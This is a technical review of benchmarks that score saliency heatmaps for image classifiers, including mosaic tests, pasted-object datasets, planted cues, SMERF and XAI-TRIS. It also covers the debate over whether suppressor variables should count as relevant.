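This score is mass accuracy with negative values set to zero and a mask that covers half the image, so an uninformative heatmap scores 0.5. A heatmap that peaks in the middle of the mosaic also scores 0.5, because it covers all four cells equally. It gains no advantage from photographers' habit of centring the subject.

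Focus needs only class labels, so it works with any labelled collection of photographs. It also avoids blanking out parts of an image. Each cell contains an unaltered photograph, and only the seams between cells are unlike the images the network was trained on.

As a check, Arias-Duart and colleagues scored Grad-CAM on 2,812 mosaics of cats and dogs. The mean score was 0.94 for a trained network and 0.49 for the same architecture with random weights. Randomising only the last layer lowered the mean to about 0.5. Scores also tended to be higher when the two cats were next to each other, especially in the top row, so Arias-Duart and colleagues place the cells at random.

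The table gives some of their mean scores. Grad-CAM++ is a variant of Grad-CAM that weights the gradients differently, and AlexNet is an older and much less accurate network than ResNet-18.

| Network and photographs | Grad-CAM | LRP | Grad-CAM++ | Integrated Gradients | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, cats and dogs | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
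| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.52 |

Grad-CAM came last or nearly last in CLEVR-XAI but does very well on mosaics, while Integrated Gradients does worse on mosaics than it did in CLEVR-XAI. The size of the target explains part of this difference. ResNet-18's last layer divides a mosaic into 14 by 14 positions, so each photograph gets a 7 by 7 grid, and Grad-CAM only has to highlight the right photograph.

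Integrated Gradients probably scores poorly because Focus discards negative values, and its heatmaps mix positive and negative pixels finely. Suppose the two cat cells contain positive values summing to 110 and negative values summing to −90, while the other two cells have sums of 100 and −100. The net total is 20 for the cats and 0 for the other photographs, yet Focus is 110/210, or 0.52. Blurring the heatmap before scoring it lets neighbouring values cancel. When Rao and colleagues did this on a related grid test, using the VGG11 network and a very wide blur, Integrated Gradients overtook Grad-CAM, and the rank correlation between the two methods' scores on individual images rose from 0.34 to 0.80. Arias-Duart and colleagues call Integrated Gradients "quasi-random", which seems too harsh because its heatmaps contain the right information at a coarser scale.

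The mask's main weakness is that it counts whole cells as relevant. If a cat fills a third of its photograph, the other two thirds of the mask is sofa and carpet, and a heatmap that highlights only the carpet scores 1.0. A mosaic therefore tests whether the heatmap picks the right photograph, not which part of it. One benefit is that when a network uses an object's surroundings, the score doesn't penalize the heatmap for highlighting them, as long as they are in the same cell.

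### The grid pointing game

Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2021), in *Convolutional Dynamic Alignment Networks for Interpretable Classifications*, use a similar grid, but each class appears in at most one cell. The score is the share of positive relevance that falls in the cell of the class being explained. For a grid of $n$ by $n$ photographs, chance is $1/n^2$, or 0.11 for their grids of nine. They use only photographs that the network classifies with high confidence, because a network that cannot classify a photograph shown alone is unlikely to locate its class in a grid.

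Despite its name, this test adds up the relevance in a whole cell instead of finding the highest pixel. Later papers do not always distinguish the two rules. *DAVE* (2026), which introduces a method for explaining vision transformers, describes its grid score as testing whether the highest point lies in the correct region. A heatmap with 30% of its relevance in the correct cell can still have its highest pixel there, so grid scores from different papers are comparable only if the code behind them applies the same rule.

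The scores in *DAVE* show that a grid can reveal a fault that a bounding box on a photograph with one main object cannot. On one transformer, a method called LeGrad put 82% of its relevance inside the object's box, the second-best result of seven methods, but it scored 29% on grids, the lowest of the seven. Its heatmaps evidently highlight objects, but do much less to separate the object of the requested class from the others. *DAVE*'s own method had the highest grid score on all four ordinary transformers, at 51% to 66%.

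### When a neighbouring photograph counts

Both tests assume that the evidence for a class lies in the cells showing that class. An ordinary network offers no such guarantee. Many classifiers compute features at each position of a coarse grid, score each position, and average the results:

$$f_c = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P} w_c \cdot a_p.$$

Here $P$ is the number of positions in the whole mosaic, $a_p$ holds the features at position $p$, and $w_c$ holds the weights for class $c$. The sum includes every position in every cell. If two cells show dogs of different breeds, the fur and ears of the second dog can raise the score for the first dog's breed. A heatmap that highlights both dogs is then accurate, but gets a lower rating for highlighting the second.

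Rao and colleagues try to limit this by using only photographs that the network classifies with at least 99% confidence. But high confidence means only that a photograph contains much more evidence for its own class than for any other, so it may still contain some evidence for the class of a neighbouring photograph.

In one mosaic tested by Arias-Duart and colleagues, part of the relevance for "peacock" fell on the round scale on an iguana's cheek, which looks like the eyespot on a peacock's feather. Focus was 0.49, compared with 0.82 for a mosaic in which the scale was hardly visible. They assumed Grad-CAM was right and attributed the low score to the network, and they propose finding such biases by searching for pairs of classes with low scores. When they use Focus this way, they assume that the explanation method is reliable, but when they use it to rank explanation methods, they assume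 that the network can tell the classes apart, so a low score alone doesn't show which assumption failed.

Rao and colleagues removed the ambiguity by changing the network. In their DiFull setting, each photograph passes through the convolutional layers separately, and each cell has its own copy of the final classification step, which averages only over that cell. The score for the top-left photograph then cannot depend on any pixel outside it, so relevance assigned anywhere else is certainly wrong. The milder DiPart setting processes the grid as a whole and restricts only the averaging, so pixels just across a border can still have some influence on the score.

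In both versions, the bottom-right cell repeats the class in the top-left cell. If the network classifies the top-left cat, a second cat in the bottom-right cell has no effect on the score. A method that highlights both cats is responding to what cats look like rather than to what the network used.

Gradient-based methods scored almost perfectly in DiFull, even though they had done poorly on ordinary grids. In DiFull, pixels outside the right cell cannot affect the score, so their gradient is zero. As Rao and colleagues acknowledge, the test does not measure which pixels a method highlights inside the right cell. RISE did badly because it covers the image with random masks and credits all visible pixels with the resulting score. Pixels in other cells therefore get credit whenever they happen to be visible along with the important ones.

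Grad-CAM highlighted both cats because it averages the gradients over all positions, which is also why it did badly on the Relation Network. Layer-CAM avoids the mistake by keeping a separate gradient for each position. In the ordinary network described by the formula above, however, both cats raise the score, so highlighting both would be correct. The failure therefore doesn't count against Grad-CAM on the classifiers people usually explain with it.

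Another remedy is to fill the other cell with something that belongs to no class. BlockMNIST, one of the benchmarks in the review by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, stacks a handwritten 0 or 1 and a block with an uninformative pattern in random order. This removes misleading evidence from a second class, but the images are far simpler than photographs.

### Counting negative relevance

The Focus metric ignores negative relevance. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (Fresz, Loercher and Huber, 2024) includes it by sorting a heatmap's values into a confusion matrix, the table that normally records a classifier's right and wrong answers. Each entry is the sum of the absolute values in that group.

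| | Cells of the target class | Other cells |
|---|---|---|
| Positive relevance | true positive (TP) | false positive (FP) |
| Negative relevance | false negative (FN) | true negative (TN) |

The usual measures for classifiers then apply to heatmaps, among them

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{sensitivity} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad \text{specificity} = \frac{TN}{TN+FP}.$$

Precision is the same as Focus. Specificity is the share of relevance in the other cells that is negative. A heatmap with 90 units of positive relevance on the cats, 10 on the other photographs and no negative values has a precision of 0.9 and a specificity of 0. Fresz and colleagues found high precision but specificity close to 0 with B-cos networks, whose layers produce their own heatmaps, because these heatmaps contain hardly any negative values. Among the other methods, the highest average specificity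 on ImageNet mosaics with ResNet-50 was below 0.6, where 0.5 is chance.

A good heatmap probably does not need a high specificity. A heatmap for "cat" scores high only if it gives negative values to a photograph of a car, but the network may treat the car as neutral. The formula ignores pixels with a value of zero, so a heatmap that leaves the car blank except for one faint positive pixel has a specificity of 0, even though it is almost exactly right if the car has no effect. The measure also needs methods that return negative values, and only four of the eight tested methods did.

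Fresz and colleagues checked whether different mosaics rank the methods in the same order. They measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. They made one set of mosaics from images of tabby cats and sports cars, and another from images of two similar breeds of mountain dog. The figures are for ResNet-50 and the four methods with negative values.

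| Agreement between mosaics | Cats and cars | Mountain dogs | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.81 | 0.24 | 0.61 |
| Sensitivity | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| Specificity | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.49 |

As one would expect, the ranking of methods by precision becomes unstable when the network can barely tell the cells apart. But the rankings by sensitivity and specificity are most stable on these dog images, probably because each method has a typical balance of positive and negative values, whatever the image shows. B-cos, for example, scores high on sensitivity and low on specificity because almost everything it returns is positive. Fresz and colleagues treat the higher agreement as a benefit of the additional measures, though they note that reliability does not prove validity. Here the agreement seems to reflect each method's typical balance of values more than the quality of its heatmaps.

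The accuracy figures also suggest that a network may not process a mosaic as it would four separate photographs. For only 44.5% of the mosaics of cats and cars, ResNet-50 gave its highest score to one of the two classes present, although the photographs came from its training set. Each class was among its five highest-scoring classes for about three quarters of the mosaics. Some of the errors may be close, such as predicting another kind of cat, but the network is clearly less certain on a grid than on a single picture.

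### Pasted objects and pairs of models

*Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang and Kim, 2019) introduces BAM, a benchmark whose images were made by cutting objects out of one collection and pasting them into scenes from another. It combines ten kinds of object, such as dogs and backpacks, with ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests, and has 1,000 images for each of the 100 combinations. The object is a third to a half the size of the scene image and lies at a random position.

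Yang and Kim trained two networks on the same images. One names the object and the other names the scene. They then removed part of each image to check what the networks rely on:

| Test images | Accuracy of the object network | Accuracy of the scene network |
|---|---|---|
| Object in scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Object on plain grey | 93.1% | 9.8% |
| Scene without object | 9.7% | 95.5% |

With ten classes, guessing gives 10% accuracy, so the object network needs the object and the scene network does not. The object still has some effect on the scene network's output, because it covers part of the scene and removing it slightly improves accuracy. The table therefore isn't evidence that the object has zero relevance for that network.

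Yang and Kim therefore claim only that the object matters more to the object network than to the scene network. To test this, they rescale each heatmap to run from 0 to 1 and take the average value over the object's pixels. $G(f)$ is the mean of these averages over the images that network $f$ classifies correctly. The model contrast score is

$$\text{MCS} = G(f_{\text{object}}) - G(f_{\text{scene}}).$$

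This relative ground truth doesn't require deciding how much relevance the object should get in either network, or which of its pixels should get it. It can still expose a bad method. Guided Backprop had low contrast because it showed the outline of a dog in much the same way whether or not the dog mattered. A blank heatmap scores 0. Grad-CAM had the highest contrast of the methods that produce heatmaps.

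The contrast score is a difference, so it still depends on how a method spreads its values. Suppose a smooth heatmap averages 0.8 over the object for one network and 0.2 for the other, while a spiky heatmap averages 0.08 and 0.02. Both methods give the object four times as much relevance in the network that relies on the object, but their contrast scores are 0.6 and 0.06. Yang and Kim introduced the comparison between networks partly because methods operate on different scales, but subtraction doesn't remove the effect of scale. A ratio would, though it becomes unstable when the second average is near zero.

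Yang and Kim also tried to vary importance in small steps. They trained ten scene networks, with dogs appearing in one scene class for the first network, two for the second, and so on up to all ten. The more classes contain dogs, the less a dog helps to identify any one of them, and when all ten do, it doesn't help at all. In effect, though, the ten networks provide only two levels of importance. Removing the dog from bamboo forest images lowered accuracy by 14 to 21 percentage points when dogs appeared in up to six classes, and by at most 2 points when they appeared in more.

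Another BAM test uses only the scene network and counts how often a method gives the pasted object less relevance than the patch of scene it covers, which was presumably more useful to the network. Grad-CAM and the plain gradient did best, although the gradient had a low contrast between networks. For a third test, Yang and Kim adjusted a picture of a dog until adding it to a scene barely changed the network's output. Most methods other than Grad-CAM and the plain gradient still changed the relevance of that region by more than 10% in over 80% of the images. All three tests check for false positives, so a method that misses something important can still do well on some of them.

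### Cues that an accurate network must use

A planted cue is useful for testing only if the network relies on it, and high accuracy doesn't always show that it does. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) examined an earlier test in which all dogs had one kind of background and all birds another. The test treated only the background as the correct answer. They trained a network on the same data and found that it was accurate with the background alone, with the animal alone and with both. A heatmap that highlighted the animal could therefore have been right.

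Their solution is to make everything except the cue useless. For two classes, the procedure has three steps:

1. Keep each photograph's label with probability $r$ and swap it for the other label otherwise.
2. Alter part of the photograph according to its new label, for instance by adding a watermark to every photograph with the new label "positive".
3. Train a network on the altered photographs and the new labels.

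A network that ignores the alteration can expect an accuracy of at most

$$p^* = \max(r,\, 1-r).$$

If a network's expected accuracy is higher than $p^*$, the best achievable from the original content alone, it must be using the alteration. With $r = 0.5$, the original content carries no information about the new label, so $p^*$ is 0.5. A network could still exceed this by luck on a small test set, but the chance of guessing at least 95% of 200 test photographs correctly is below one in $10^{43}$.

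The mask also has to include places where a cue is absent. If positive photographs have a watermark at the top and negative ones have it at the bottom, a network can recognise a negative photograph by checking that the top is empty, so a heatmap that highlights the empty top edge is correct. Zhou and colleagues therefore use the joint effective region, which combines the areas that any of the alterations would have changed in that photograph.

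They trained 100 networks on pairs of similar bird species with $r = 0.5$, using watermarks, blurring, noise and changes of brightness or hue. About 70% of the networks exceeded 95% accuracy. For these, nearly all the relevance should fall inside the region, but none of the five explanation methods achieved this consistently. The best was SHAP, which estimates a region's contribution by comparing many combinations of visible and hidden regions. It put 69% of its relevance inside regions that covered 40% of the image on average, compared with 40% for a uniform heatmap.

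This is a much stronger inference than one from accuracy alone, but it has gaps:

- It shows that the network used the cue, and only $r = 0.5$ with near-perfect accuracy shows that it used little else. With $r = 0.8$, a network with 90% accuracy may be using both the watermark and the bird.
- It does not show which pixels of the altered region mattered. A network may recognise a watermark from one letter, just as it may recognise a cat from one ear in a mosaic.
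- Pixels outside the region carry no information about the new label by themselves, but a network can still depend on them. To notice that one area is unusually bright, it may compare that area with the rest of the picture. The surrounding pixels then act as suppressors, and a faithful heatmap would give them some relevance.
- The planted cue is easier to find than most real ones. It determines the label completely, while a hospital's watermark would compete with genuine signs of disease.

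Because of this last gap, failing the test is more informative than passing it. If a method misses the only useful cue in a picture, there is little reason to trust it with weaker cues. Yang and Kim make the same argument for BAM, which they regard as an easier test than natural images.

### One image under several rules

In all these tests, a single region determines the answer, but real networks may combine several regions. Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, give the example of a network that recognises a baseball bat by the hitter and the glove. To imitate such cases, their benchmark SMERF uses black images of 64 by 64 pixels that can contain three white objects, namely a letter, a large box of 10 by 10 pixels and a small box of 4 by 4. The letter can be A, B or absent, and each box can be present or absent, which gives twelve kinds of image.

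Kim and colleagues label the images by seven different rules and train a separate network for each rule. The table shows how five of the rules apply to a single image with the letter A and both boxes. The other two rules mark both boxes as relevant.

| Rule | Label | Relevant objects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 if the large box is present, otherwise 0 | 1 | large box |
| 0 for the letter A, 1 for B | 0 | letter |
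| 1 if both boxes are present, otherwise 0 | 1 | both boxes |
| With a small box, the letter decides; without one, the large box decides | 0 | small box and letter |
| With a large box, the letter decides; without one, the small box decides | 0 | large box and letter |

The pixels are identical in every row, so nobody could draw the right mask from the image alone. To confirm that a network follows its rule, Kim and colleagues test it on new images of every kind. Some kinds differ in a single object, so near-perfect accuracy on every kind shows that the network's answer depends only on the right objects. A single overall accuracy is weaker evidence because it can hide a whole group of failures.

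Heatmaps are scored by mass accuracy, the share of relevance that falls on the relevant objects, and a score above one half counts as a success. For the two rules that involve one object, most methods succeeded on average, but the gradient, SmoothGrad, Deconvnet and Guided Backprop did not. For the five rules that combine objects, every method scored lower, and only one variant of LRP, on one rule, succeeded on all the kinds of image. Integrated Gradients highlighted nearly every visible object whatever the rule, so its heatmaps would not help a user discover which rule the network had learned.

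Relevance also moved to irrelevant objects whenever they were visible, even under the simplest rules. This matches the fault Brandt and colleagues found with repeated concepts.

The black background, like the grey floor in CLEVR-XAI, probably helped some methods more than others. Gradient×Input automatically assigns it zero relevance, as does Integrated Gradients with a black reference image. When Kim and colleagues replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums, every method's worst results fell far below one half, even for the simple rules.

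The fixed threshold of one half ignores the size of the objects. The large box covers 100 pixels and the small one 16, so a heatmap with equal values on all pixels of both boxes puts 86% of its relevance on the large box and 14% on the small one. This heatmap doesn't reflect any rule, but it passes easily if only the large box counts as relevant and fails if only the small one does.

SMERF's masks also do not account for missing objects. Under the rule that requires both boxes, an image with only the large box has the label 0 and an empty mask, even though the network outputs 0 because the small box is missing. Zhou and colleagues could mark the place where a cue would have been, but SMERF's objects appear at random positions, so there is no specific place to mark for a missing box.

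### Small shapes on crowded pages

*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, May 2026) again uses a single relevant object but makes it much harder to find. Each image shows a filled or empty circle, square or triangle on a crowded page from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. The shapes vary in colour, rotation, size and position, and some are very small. All six classes share the same distribution of backgrounds, and the test images use pages that the networks have not seen in training. The background therefore gives no clue to the class, unlike in ImageNet, where many birds appear in front of trees.

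Four networks reached about 99% accuracy, and Domeniconi and colleagues conclude that the regions the networks use can reasonably be assumed to match the shapes. The accuracy does show that the networks found the shapes, but a network could recognise a triangle from a corner and two edges without using the rest. Empty shapes are also a problem if only the drawn outline counts as relevant. To tell an empty square from a filled one, a network has to check the interior, which is just background in the empty square. A heatmap that highlights the interior then scores lower, even though the network needed that region.

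They score a heatmap $L$ against the mask $M$ by cosine similarity, which treats both as long lists of numbers:

$$\text{sim}(L, M) = \frac{\sum_p L_p M_p}{\sqrt{\sum_p L_p^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_p M_p^2}}.$$

For a uniform heatmap this gives $\sqrt{K/N}$, where $K/N$ is the mask's share of the image. If the shape covers 4% of the image, a uniform heatmap scores 0.20, compared with a mass accuracy of 0.04. A heatmap spread evenly over half the shape and zero elsewhere scores 0.71. If the network uses only that half, this heatmap is perfect but still scores 0.29 below the maximum.

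Domeniconi and colleagues use the benchmark mainly to judge metrics that need no mask. They computed heatmaps with ten explanation methods and checked how closely each metric followed the cosine similarity. Average Drop, a popular measure of how much the class score falls when only the highlighted pixels remain visible, followed it least closely. Average Drop can also give good scores to useless heatmaps, such as one with the value 0.5 at nearly every pixel. Their own metric, ARCC, followed the cosine similarity most closely. It combines a pixel-removal test with two other measures, one that rewards small highlighted areas and one that rewards heatmaps that stay the same when the method explains the masked image.

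On FunnyBirds, a benchmark of artificial birds, ARCC performed about as well as the pixel-removal test alone. Its lead on the shapes may therefore depend partly on the mask and the score. ARCC agrees best with a measure that rewards filling the whole shape. That measure identifies the most faithful heatmaps only if the networks used the whole shape.

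## Masks based on statistical dependence: the XAI-TRIS benchmark

The masks of Domeniconi and colleagues show where they placed a shape. *XAI-TRIS*, by Benedict Clark, Rick Wilming and Stefan Haufe (preprint 2023, journal article 2024), instead requires a relevant pixel to be statistically associated with the label or linked to it by construction. Under this definition, called data-based relevance, a heatmap can lose points for marking pixels that the network uses, and many researchers reject that consequence.

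### Two shapes in noise

Each image has one or two figures on a background of 64 by 64 grey pixels. Each figure is made of four square blocks arranged as a T or an L. The benchmark has four problems, each with two classes.

| Problem | First class | Second class |
|---|---|---|
| LIN | T near the top left | L near the bottom right |
| MULT | as in LIN, but the shape multiplies the background | as in LIN, but the shape multiplies the background |
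| RIGID | T anywhere, turned by a multiple of 90 degrees | L anywhere, turned by a multiple of 90 degrees |
| XOR | T and L both brighter or both darker than the background | one of them brighter, the other darker |

In every problem except MULT, an image is a weighted sum,

$$x = \alpha\, s + (1-\alpha)\,\eta,$$

where $s$ contains the shape, $\eta$ contains the background, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the shape stands out. The background is either white noise, in which every pixel varies independently (WHITE), the same noise after heavy blurring, so that neighbouring pixels resemble each other (CORR), or a grey photograph from ImageNet. Four problems and three backgrounds make twelve datasets of 40,000 images each.

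Clark, Wilming and Haufe trained a linear model, a fully connected network and a convolutional network. They chose $\alpha$ for each dataset so that average accuracy reached at least 80%. Then they applied sixteen explanation methods, including Integrated Gradients, LRP, LIME and several versions of SHAP. They also included four baselines that ignore the model: the Sobel and Laplace edge filters, random numbers, and the image itself used as a heatmap.

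### From dependence to a mask

The basic rule is that a pixel is relevant if the shape changes its value. In LIN and MULT, an empty position can also be evidence, as with the watermarks of Zhou and colleagues. If there is no L at the bottom right, the image must show a T. The mask for these two problems therefore covers the positions of both shapes in every image.

The edge of the mask depends on a chosen cut-off. The software blurs each shape slightly to blend it into the background, and a Gaussian blur spreads a trace of the shape over the whole image. Taken literally, the rule would make every pixel relevant. *XAI-TRIS* therefore ignores values below 5% of the maximum. Along a straight edge, this puts the boundary about two pixels outside the drawn block. A cut-off of 1% would add roughly one more pixel. The two drawn shapes cover 12.5% of the image, or about a fifth with their margins,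 so a uniform heatmap has a mass accuracy of about 0.2.

In RIGID the mask covers only the shape that is present, because a missing L could have been anywhere. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) note in *Feature salience* that when a watermark changes position, the evidence of its absence is likewise spread over the whole image. Marking the whole image would give every heatmap a perfect mass accuracy, so the benchmark leaves this evidence out. The T and the L both contain a row of three blocks and differ only in where the fourth block is attached. Because the mask covers the whole shape, a heatmap that highlights just the row gets full mass accuracy, although the row alone can't distinguish a T from an L.

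The XOR problem fits the definition less well. The four combinations of bright and dark are equally common, so a pixel in the T is bright half the time and dark half the time in both classes. It helps predict the label only when compared with a pixel in the L. *XAI-TRIS* states that its XOR mask matches the set of pixels that depend on the label, but by its own formulas no single pixel does. The mask is still sensible, since no network can solve the problem without both shapes. However, it is based on how the images were made rather than on a test of each pixel.

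### An input that helps without informing

The blurred background is there to create suppressors. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, analyse the smallest possible case, with two inputs and a label $y$ that is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability:

$$x_1 = y + \eta_1, \qquad x_2 = \eta_2.$$

The two noises are Gaussian with standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$. Only $x_1$ depends on the label. But $x_2$ gives a hint about the noise in $x_1$, and the best estimate of $\eta_1$ from $x_2$ is $c\,(s_1/s_2)\,x_2$. Subtracting this estimate leaves

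$$x_1 - c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}\,x_2 = y + \text{noise with variance } s_1^2(1-c^2).$$

The best linear classifier therefore has weights proportional to $(1,\ -c\,s_1/s_2)$. With variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, this is about $(1, -1.01)$, so the uninformative input gets as much weight as the informative one. The normal distribution then gives these accuracies:

| Classifier | Variance of the remaining noise | Accuracy |
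|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ only | 0.80 | 87% |
| $x_2$ only | no signal | 50% |
| Both, with the best weights | 0.29 | 97% |
| The same weights, after the noises become uncorrelated | 1.31 | 81% |

Even here, the size of the weight is a poor measure of importance. The weight has $s_2$ in its denominator, so recording $x_2$ in units ten times as large makes the weight ten times as large without changing any prediction.

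In a CORR image, a pixel just outside the shape corresponds to $x_2$. It shares most of its noise with a neighbour inside the shape, so subtracting one from the other removes the shared noise. *XAI-TRIS* suggests that in photographs, a patch of background can show the general lighting, which a network may use to correct the brightness of the object.

Wilming and colleagues worked out what common methods return for $x_2$. The gradient of a linear model is simply its weights, so it marks $x_2$. LIME, Integrated Gradients and SHAP mark it too. So do counterfactual explanations, which look for the smallest change to the inputs that would flip the answer. The methods that give $x_2$ exactly zero all draw on the statistics of the training data. One of them, the Pattern method, replaces each weight with the covariance between the input and the model's output. For $x_2$ this is

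$$\text{Cov}\!\left(x_2,\; x_1 - c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}\,x_2\right) = c\,s_1 s_2 - c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}\,s_2^2 = 0.$$

Removal tests don't help settle this disagreement. Setting $x_2$ to zero lowers accuracy from 97% to 87%, so a heatmap that marks $x_2$ scores better on a deletion curve.

The definition of relevance now has to separate suppressors from the XOR pixels. Dependence on the label isn't enough to do this, because both kinds of pixel are uninformative alone and informative in combination with others. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, accept that scoring inputs one at a time misses such interactions. Their example, a label equal to the product of two random inputs, works for inputs of $-1$ and $+1$, but with the 0 and 1 they specify, each input is informative on its own. One could instead call a pixel relevant if it belongs to a minimal informative set, meaning a set that is informative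 about the label while none of its smaller subsets is. A T pixel and an L pixel form such a set in XOR. The suppressor $x_2$ belongs to none, because $x_1$ is already informative without it. With Gaussian noise, this rule reproduces the masks for all three problems with fixed positions, apart from the 5% cut-off.

### Should a heatmap mark the suppressor?

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) requires that any input a method marks as important have a statistical association with the label. Its strongest argument is that people may otherwise draw the wrong conclusions from explanations. Suppose a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age, while normal blood pressure rises with age. A good model corrects each reading for age, and most explanation methods will then mark age as important. A doctor who knows that age is unrelated to the disease may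 reject a sound model, and a researcher may wrongly report age as a new risk factor.

Martin and Haufe give an example in which even the sign of an attribution misleads. A patient eats breakfast before a blood sugar test. The more carbohydrates the breakfast contained, the less a high reading points to diabetes, so the explanation gives carbohydrates a negative value. This value could be misread as meaning that a high-carbohydrate breakfast protects against diabetes.

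Once the classifier has subtracted the shared noise, its output is also statistically independent of $x_2$, so knowing $x_2$ alone doesn't help someone guess the classifier's answer. It therefore seems odd to say that the classifier bases its answers on $x_2$.

A single case can support the other side of the argument. When $x_1 = 0.5$ and $x_2 = 1$, the first input alone suggests the positive class, but the classifier computes $0.5 - 1.01 = -0.51$ and outputs the negative class. With $x_2 = 0$, it would have output the positive class. A heatmap that assigns zero to $x_2$ leaves out the reason for this difference. That omission could be harmful. If the noises stop being correlated, say because a hospital replaces one of two sensors, accuracy falls to 81% (last row of the table), which is worse than using $x_1$ alone. Anyone checking the model beforehand would want to know that it relies on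 $x_2$.

Haufe and his co-authors are thinking mainly of changes that affect the object and the background together, as when the weather changes the lighting on both. The correction keeps the output steady in that case. But occlusion tests edit only the background pixels, which changes the output.

Haufe and colleagues reply to the sensor example that readers can't learn an input's role from a single number, and that the right response depends on the role. Removing a hospital's watermark makes a network that relies on it more robust, while removing a suppressor makes a network less accurate. In hiring, a model may give weight to a protected attribute to cancel that attribute's influence on the other inputs. These points are true and justify reporting the role alongside the relevance, but they don't justify assigning zero relevance to an input that can change the answer.

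Relevance based on the data also has false positives. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model to predict deaths using age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index. They then computed Shapley values, which average an input's contribution over all combinations of the other inputs. Body mass index still received credit in the version that respects correlations in the data, but received none in the version that breaks them.

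Chen and colleagues compared the two versions on two tasks. For loan applicants, the version that breaks correlations was much better at finding changes that lowered the model's estimate of their risk. For a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, the version that preserves correlations found more of the 40. They conclude that the best version depends on the purpose.

That dispute is still open, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists researchers on both sides. Some object that the version that respects correlations conflates association with causation, others that breaking correlations feeds the model input combinations that never occur. Choosing between the versions does not settle the question of suppressors, because both mark $x_2$. In the version that respects correlations, $x_2$ contributes nothing alone but changes the expected output once $x_1$ is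 known, so the average of the two contributions is generally not zero.

Haufe and colleagues concede that a developer who wants to drop unused inputs needs a list of everything the model uses, and that no single explanation can serve every purpose. The two sides therefore disagree less than the tone of their papers suggests. When the benchmark uses white noise and fixed positions, a background pixel carries no information and can't help cancel noise, so an ideal classifier ignores it and both sides should accept the mask. With the blurred background, a low score may mean that a heatmap is wrong, or that it correctly shows a network cancelling noise.

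Clark, Wilming and Haufe did not test which pixels their networks depend on, but the accuracies give a hint. In LIN, the linear model reached 89.7% on white noise with $\alpha = 0.03$ and 100% on the blurred background with a weaker signal, $\alpha = 0.02$, so it must have been comparing pixels to cancel noise. Some of those pixels may lie inside the mask, since the blurred margin of the shape would work as well as the background beside it.

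No one knows how often suppressors distort explanations outside such experiments. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), an earlier benchmark with a linear problem, says their effect in practice is hard to estimate and recommends simulations that imitate each field's data.

### Measuring how far the relevance has to travel

*XAI-TRIS* scores heatmaps by mass accuracy, by rank accuracy (under the name precision) and by the earth mover's distance. This last measure treats the heatmap as a pile of earth and asks how much work it takes to reshape it into the mask. After taking absolute values and scaling both to a total of 1, let $\gamma_{pq}$ be the amount moved from pixel $p$ to pixel $q$, and let $d_{pq}$ be the distance between them in pixels. The cost is

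$$\text{OT} = \min_{\gamma \ge 0} \sum_{p,q} \gamma_{pq}\, d_{pq},$$

where the amounts leaving $p$ must add up to the heatmap's value there, and the amounts arriving at $q$ must add up to $1/K$ for each of the mask's $K$ pixels and to zero elsewhere. The score is

$$\text{EMD} = 1 - \frac{\text{OT}}{\delta_{\max}},$$

with $\delta_{\max}$ the largest distance in the image, about 89 pixels. Unlike mass accuracy, this measure distinguishes a near miss from a distant one. It also squeezes scores towards the top: a heatmap whose relevance all lies 9 pixels from where it belongs still scores 0.90.

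Clark, Wilming and Haufe wanted a measure that is lenient when a heatmap covers only part of the mask, because a network may need only part of the shape. They compared several artificial heatmaps on an 8 by 8 pixel version of the benchmark, where the shapes are one pixel thick. The heatmap that traced the shape's outline scored lowest, below one that highlighted some of the shape's pixels.

The leniency disappears when the mask has two separate parts. Suppose a strip is 100 pixels long and its mask is two narrow marks, at positions 25 and 75. If a heatmap puts all its relevance on the first mark, half of it must move 50 pixels, an average of 25 pixels overall, so the score is 0.75. The relevance in a uniform heatmap must move only 12.5 pixels on average, so it scores about 0.87. Mass accuracy gives the first heatmap a perfect score and the uniform one a score close to 0.

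LIN and MULT have masks of this kind. A network can solve either problem by checking only for a T at the top left. A faithful heatmap for that network would highlight only one of the two positions, and the earth mover's distance would penalise it heavily for omitting the other. *XAI-TRIS* acknowledges that its measures don't fully allow for partial use of the mask, and gives this as the reason for adding mass accuracy.

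### An edge filter beats most methods

No explanation method was best throughout. The same method could also score very differently on two accurate networks, especially in RIGID, where heatmaps were mostly better for the convolutional network than for the fully connected one.

The result that drew most attention is that the Laplace filter, which does not use the network, outscored nearly all the explanation methods in RIGID and XOR with the blurred background. In RIGID it scored highest for the fully connected network and close to the highest for the convolutional one.

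The blurred background explains much of this. It changes so slowly from pixel to pixel that an edge filter returns almost nothing there, but the filter responds strongly to the outline of the shape, which the mask's two-pixel margin includes. The shapes are also far more visible in RIGID than elsewhere, with $\alpha$ at 0.375, compared with 0.02 in LIN, and Clark, Wilming and Haufe advise caution about these results. The filter's success shows that the mask is easy to find in these images, but not that the heatmaps misrepresent the networks, since a heatmap that correctly includes suppressors would also score worse than the filter.

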